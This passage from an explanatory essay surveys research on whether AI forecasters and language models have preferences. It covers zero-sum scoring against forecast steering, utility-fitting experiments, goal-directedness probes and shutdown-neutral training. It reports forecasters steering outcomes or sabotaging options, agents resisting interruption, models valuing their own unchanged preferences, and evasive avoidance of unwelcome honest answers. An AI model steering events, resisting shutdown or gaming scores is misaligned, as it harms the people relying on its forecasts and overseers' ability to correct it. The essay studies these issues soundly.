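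Hudson's solution is to consult at least two forecasters and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters who report r and s for an event with probability p, the first earns on average

[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²] − [1 − p(1 − p) − (s − p)²] = (s − p)² − (r − p)²

The term that rewarded predictable events cancels out. Making the event easier or harder to forecast affects both forecasters equally, so neither gains from it.

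The owner also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, she judges each robot by the most favourable forecast it receives. Suppose both forecasters report 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B. The owner runs B, and each forecaster earns zero. Either could do better by honestly reporting 0.6 for A. The owner would then run A, and the honest forecaster would earn 0.55² ≈ 0.30 while the other lost the same amount. If one forecaster instead reports 0.8 for B, the owner runs B, and an honest rival wins by 0.7² = 0.49. In every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where neither forecaster can do better by changing only their own, the owner runs A and both forecasters report its chances correctly.

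Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can work. He concludes that this sort of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident during AI training, so developers would have to build it in.

Forecasts for the option not taken are less reliable, because nobody scores them. The owner can get honest forecasts for more options by choosing at random among them. Unlike in Chen's method, she needs to include only options she would be willing to take if she knew the truth. She could also choose an option on which the forecasters disagree whenever there is one. In theory this makes the forecasters honest about everything, but even tiny errors would leave her choosing more or less at random.

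The options must also be described in enough detail. A diner who asks only which restaurant he will enjoy most leaves the forecaster free to influence what he orders when he gets there. Listing every dish in every restaurant makes a long list, but Hudson shows that the diner can search it by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 dishes.

### What the theorem assumes and what the experiments found

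The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose one of them knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both robots, which earns it 0.75 whatever happens. The owner averages the two forecasts for each robot, which would also work for two forecasters if they shared the same knowledge and her preferences satisfied independence. If the informed forecaster is honest, A runs and the forecaster earns 0.76 − 0.75 = 0.01. If it reports 0.05 for A, the averages are 0.275 for A and 0.30 for B, so B runs and the forecaster earns 0.91 − 0.75 = 0.16. Its rival's ignorance lets it gain by misreporting, as the wrong opening price let the last trader in the decision market do.

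Hudson considers this less worrying if both forecasters are copies of one model. But their honesty then depends on whether they follow causal or evidential decision theory. A copy that follows causal decision theory treats the other's report as fixed, so it has a reason to be honest. A copy that follows evidential decision theory expects the other to report whatever it reports, so it expects a score of zero in every case and has no reason to prefer honesty.

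The theorem also covers only influence through the forecast. A forecaster that could act in other ways might still sabotage robot A after predicting a worse result for it than the rival forecaster did.

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated user chose among the actions, usually favouring those that looked best according to the forecasts. The models learned to maximise a logarithmic score, and the training deliberately rewarded them for influencing the user's choice.

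Models without the zero-sum payment became the most accurate about the action the user took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's average utility stopped improving. With the zero-sum payment, both kinds of accuracy increased, and the user's average utility rose to a higher level than without it. The differences were statistically significant.

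In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the choice of action. Hudson then trained some without any reward for steering and others with zero-sum scoring. The scoring worked best when the two competing forecasts came from the same model but differed slightly, and this version removed the steering faster and more completely than taking away the reward did. Hudson suspects that small disagreements give the more accurate forecaster a reason to get a neglected action chosen.

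These experiments show that maximising accuracy can produce steering and that competition can prevent it, at least in a small world. They do not show how often ordinary training would produce steering, because Hudson built the reward for it into the training.

### When an honest price still misleads

Honest forecasts can mislead someone who misreads them. A conditional price estimates how likely a result is if we learn that a choice was made, which can differ from how likely the choice would make it. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) gives the example of a market on whether Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, will come out against the sweetener aspartame, conditional on giving up the pseudonym. A contract costs $0.12 and pays $1 if both things happen, and buyers get their money back if the blogger stays pseudonymous. Even if 12% is exactly right as a conditional probability,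 it doesn't show what effect giving up the pseudonym would have, because whatever led to that decision might also have changed the blogger's mind about aspartame.

The market on the departing chief executive had the same fault, since his departure suggested a hidden crisis. Others had noticed this fault earlier. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which it leads a society that governs itself by such markets to make the wrong decision in the 2016 US presidential election.

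Critics of futarchy say the problem remains even if the owner promises to follow the prices whatever else she learns, because the prices reflect what other traders know. A defender replied that the prices need not measure the effects correctly as long as the better option has the higher price. But the advertising campaign that could be approved before the news arrived had the higher price, even though it would lose money on average.

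Hanson (2025), in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, answers that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem, as he and others had noted before. Recall that the executive's company had a 20% chance of being in crisis, was worth 60 in a crisis and 100 otherwise, and would gain 5 from a new executive. Now suppose the contracts count only if a coin toss decides whether he goes. His departure no longer says anything about a crisis, so the prices are

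0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 105 = 97 if he leaves
0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 100 = 92 if he stays

The difference of 5 is the effect of replacing him.

The board must be willing to toss the coin occasionally, and traders will usually get their money back. If the coin decides only one case in a thousand, they have little reason to study the company unless the payments are very large. One proposal is to run a thousand such markets on different questions and announce that only one, chosen at random, will count. Traders could then use the same money in all of them.

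### What a model of a forecaster has to include

The squared-error forecaster gets the same average score with a robot that succeeds 10% of the time as with one that succeeds 90% of the time, and a worse score with one that succeeds half the time. No utility function over success and failure can represent this ranking. If 10% and 90% chances of success have the same expected utility, then success and failure must have the same utility, which makes a 50% chance just as good. However, the forecaster does maximise expected utility over pairs of a report and an outcome, with its score as the utility.

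The forecaster's apparent preferences about the world therefore change with its situation. In Hudson's hospital, it steers patients away from care because a 90% risk of death is easier to predict than a 20% risk. If care reduced the risk to 5%, honest forecasts would score about 0.95, and the forecaster would have a reason to steer patients towards care. An observer who concluded from the first case that it wanted patients to die would be wrong about the second. To predict its behaviour, she needs to know its scoring rule and how people respond to its forecasts.

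She also needs to know how developers trained the model. A model that learns by small corrections on past records, which its forecasts could not affect, gets no reward for steering events. Hudson describes several ways steering could still arise. The model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or competition might favour models whose forecasts happen to make events more predictable. What the model learned from past records might also generalise badly to situations where its forecasts affect the outcome. The scoring rule alone is therefore weak evidence about how a trained forecaster produces its forecasts.

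A forecaster that tries to maximise its total score over many years would fit the end-state model better. It would gain from any state of the world that made later events easy to forecast, such as a warehouse where nothing ever moves. It could rank states by how easy they made later events to forecast, as long as its scoring rule and the questions it was asked stayed the same.

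## What experiments on AI systems show about their preferences

Developers train a language model first to continue text and then to act as a helpful assistant. They do not write a ranking of outcomes into the model, so researchers investigate whether it has one by studying its answers, its actions and its activations (the numbers its network computes while producing output).

### Choosing between described outcomes

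Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between them two at a time. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

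They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should pick x about 92% of the time.

The utility function fitted the answers of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes were cyclic (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. In another test, two starting situations each led to a good or a bad ending, with different probabilities. In larger models, the utility of each starting situation was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its endings,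 as it would be for an agent that cared only about end states.

Other papers have repeated the main result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models and correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose, and again the more capable models had fewer circular preferences.

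A utility function therefore predicts answers to questions like these well. But Mazeika and colleagues gave the models only states of the world to choose between, so the answers could not show whether a model also has preferences about how a state comes about.

### What happens when the options change

As an outcome improves, a consistent model should never become less likely to choose it over a given alternative. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome and compared all seven with 30 fixed alternatives.

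Across 16 configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences met this standard. The worst score was 10.1%, from a model without assistant training, and the best was 80.1%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Larger models did not reliably score higher. With reasoning off, the nano, mini and full-size versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised all three scores but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

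Ajayi and colleagues asked each question ten times in each order, using a setting at which a model nearly always repeats itself. This makes the standard strict, because a single changed answer could make a sequence of seven fail. The models generally favoured the stronger versions, and they picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly. But many contradicted that judgement when they compared the same versions with something else. A fitted ranking is therefore a less reliable guide to choices left out of the fit.

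A model's answers also depend on whether it may decline to choose. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave the same model a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it consistently valued lives of all nationalities equally. When they removed the midpoint, its answers showed a hierarchy of countries.

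Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare abstract values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". Between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. The researchers then compared the remaining answers with the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, allowing neutral answers about the abstract values raised the correlation from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

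The models could give these neutral answers without having gaps in their preferences. Somebody with a complete ranking of detailed situations could also say that the choice between privacy and truthfulness depends on the case. The usual test for a gap, improving one option slightly, would give better evidence.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates models' utilities from the probabilities that the models give to the option labels on a menu. The estimated attitudes to risk make economic sense, but the models also respond to features of the menu that have no economic meaning.

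### Whether models act on their stated preferences

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They told each of seven models that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of each prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models then judged the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes.

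Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Work from prompts that stressed the need for good work won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect extra effort.

These models may do their best whatever the prize, and they may not have believed in the sponsor. The result is therefore better evidence that the rankings don't motivate effort than that the models have no rankings. Promised outcomes did make a difference when they were harmful, since work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated cause. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so the models may have been reacting to the subject matter and not to the prospect of causing a bad result.

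In economic games, too, models' answers predict their behaviour imperfectly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses those preferences to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions are most consistently wrong about how much money the model ends up with. Errors about the other player's earnings and about the environment vary with the game and the model.

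Models may not act on the preferences they state, so Wang and colleagues made them carry out what they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose to do a task a certain number of times or twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When the tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose fewer repetitions more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

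In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, and then wrote questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every category of question that people had asked. The models may have been drawn to that kind of writing, or they may have chosen the questions whose answers they were already most likely to produce. In either case, the choices concern what the model does, so they fit a preference over actions at least as well as one over end states.

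### Finding a goal square

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B with its apparent beliefs. The model received a complete map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

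The researchers then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The probe identified about 70% to 76% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Those mistakes resemble the warehouse robot's mistake of driving to a charger that its map shows in the wrong place.

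This is some evidence that the model represents an end state and moves towards it, but it is not conclusive. A wrong move can match an inaccurate map by chance, especially on open floor, where two of the four directions are often equally good. Overall, the real grid explained the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did. The researchers also did not establish that the information they decoded causes the moves. When they replaced activations with those from a different grid, the model's choices changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once.

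Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

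An agent that cared only about reaching the goal square would have no reason to favour the key. The model might prefer histories in which it collects keys, or end states in which it holds one. The researchers suspect that it favours the key out of a habit learned from text about games, where keys usually lead to progress.

### Wrong goals and inconsistent mistakes

If a model reliably pursued the wrong end state, it should keep failing in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

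error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual results differ from the average. The measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error.

Suppose a coding agent passes a software test in 80% of its attempts, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average squared error is 0.20, of which 0.04 is bias and 0.16 is variance, so its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 80%. If it passes 10% of the time, the error is 0.90, of which 0.81 is bias and 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 10%.

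Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance, which the researchers call incoherence. This was true even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more incoherent on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy.

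Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned the right target faster than they learned to keep moving towards it.

This counts against the expectation that failures by capable systems will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. It conflicts less with Soares's claim that an agent must keep returning to its target to succeed at long tasks, because incoherence measures the share of errors that are erratic, not the number of errors. A model can fail less often even as a larger share of its remaining failures are erratic.

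However, neither the bias nor the variance in an agent's errors corresponds closely to its goal. A coding agent that lacks the skill to pass a test will fail it every time, which counts as bias even if the agent is trying to pass. An agent with a stable goal can have high variance if its success depends on a lucky idea early on.

### The task or the score

Training rewards a model for a score that stands in for what the developers want. Hägele and colleagues therefore split bias again, into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from the developers' intentions. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. In the grid, too, reaching the square was both the task and the measure of success. So neither experiment can show whether a model pursues the score or the outcome the developers want. Testing this would require a situation where a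 model can get a high score without achieving that outcome, as with a robot that can hold a photograph in front of its camera.

One of Wang and colleagues' results comes closer. Models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if it would help the person asking. Such questions were rated 310 points lower than otherwise similar ones on the scale used to rank chess players, which means models would choose the other question about 86% of the time.

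Training that rewards answers people like could produce this tendency. If it did, the scoring would have shaped the models' preferences, but that wouldn't mean the models were trying to obtain a score. None of the models had a way to interfere with a score.

### Training an agent to be neutral about shutdown

Developers can train at least some preferences into a model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* trained an open-source model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and recovered both levels from the model's choices on menus it had not seen in training. It is harder to train a capable agent to accept being switched off.

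Soares and colleagues in 2015, and Thornley in 2024, proved that agents meeting a few innocent-looking conditions often have an incentive to cause or prevent their own shutdown. One of these conditions is that the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose the warehouse robot likes making deliveries and considers being switched off after one delivery exactly as good as working longer and making three. If the longer job includes a fourth delivery, a robot with complete and transitive preferences must prefer it, which gives the robot a reason to delay the switch-off. If the longer job includes only two deliveries, the robot prefers the early switch-off and has a reason to hasten it.

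Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. A delivery robot of this kind prefers three deliveries to two if it will be switched off at noon in either case, but it has no preference between being switched off at noon and at six, however many deliveries each involves. On his definition, an agent prefers one history to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

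Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train this pattern. Their agents moved around small grids and collected coins of different values. In the main example, a run ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The agent played 64 runs in a row on the same grid without being able to tell which run it was in. In run i, a coin of value c earned

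λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ was 0.9. Each time the agent repeats a length, coins in later runs of that length are worth less.

If the agent has played seven long runs and three short ones, collecting everything it can is worth 0.9² = 0.81 in another long run and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 in a short one. Over 64 runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns at most about 19, while one that chooses the length by coin toss and collects all it can earns about 67 on average.

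Thornley and colleagues used two measures:

- Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length of the run.
- Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length.

With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Any policy that maximises the new reward provably has the highest possible usefulness and neutrality. In experiments, agents trained with this reward learned to be both useful and neutral, and they did not need many more runs than agents with an ordinary reward to learn to collect coins effectively.

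Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained to choose at random in a grid need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Outside the grid, they say, the agent chooses between lotteries over histories of different lengths. Under further conditions they expect advanced agents to meet, it would never give anything up to shift probability from one length to another, so it would have no reason to put effort into resisting. The argument depends on those conditions and on the agent keeping the gaps in its preferences.

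The coin experiment also does not establish that the agents' preferences had gaps. Suppose an agent had a complete ranking and valued each run by the share of the available coins it collected. It would consider the best short run and the best long run equally good, so it could choose between them at random and behave just as the trained agents did. Removing the best coin on the short route after training could distinguish the two kinds of agent. The agent with the complete ranking would then always choose the long run, while an agent with a gap would keep choosing at random.

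Other evidence on shutdown is mixed. Thornley and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which one learning algorithm produced an agent that allowed people to interrupt it and another produced an agent that learned to resist interruption. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences had changed, but point out that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

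### Whose preferences they are

A language model can play many characters, and the preferences it displays may be those of the character it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trains probes on the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which tasks the models choose. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier found that activations predict utilities, and do so better in larger models. When a model was playing an evil character, pushing its activations in the direction the probe associated with higher utility made it behave more evilly. That direction therefore seems to track what the current character would favour.

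This makes it hard to say what a fitted utility function describes. It might be a ranking that guides the model in any role, the preferences of the default assistant, or a habit of answering certain questions in a particular way. All three would produce much the same answers to the forced choices. None of these experiments distinguishes between them while also testing whether the model prefers the end state or the route to it, and whether it prefers completing the task or getting the score.

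A test could put a language model in charge of the warehouse robot and independently vary the character the model plays, the routes available to the same bay, and whether a false entry in the delivery record earns full marks. If the model still brought the crate to the right bay in every role, took whichever route was open and ignored the false entry, attributing to it a preference for that end state would be the simplest way to predict its behaviour.
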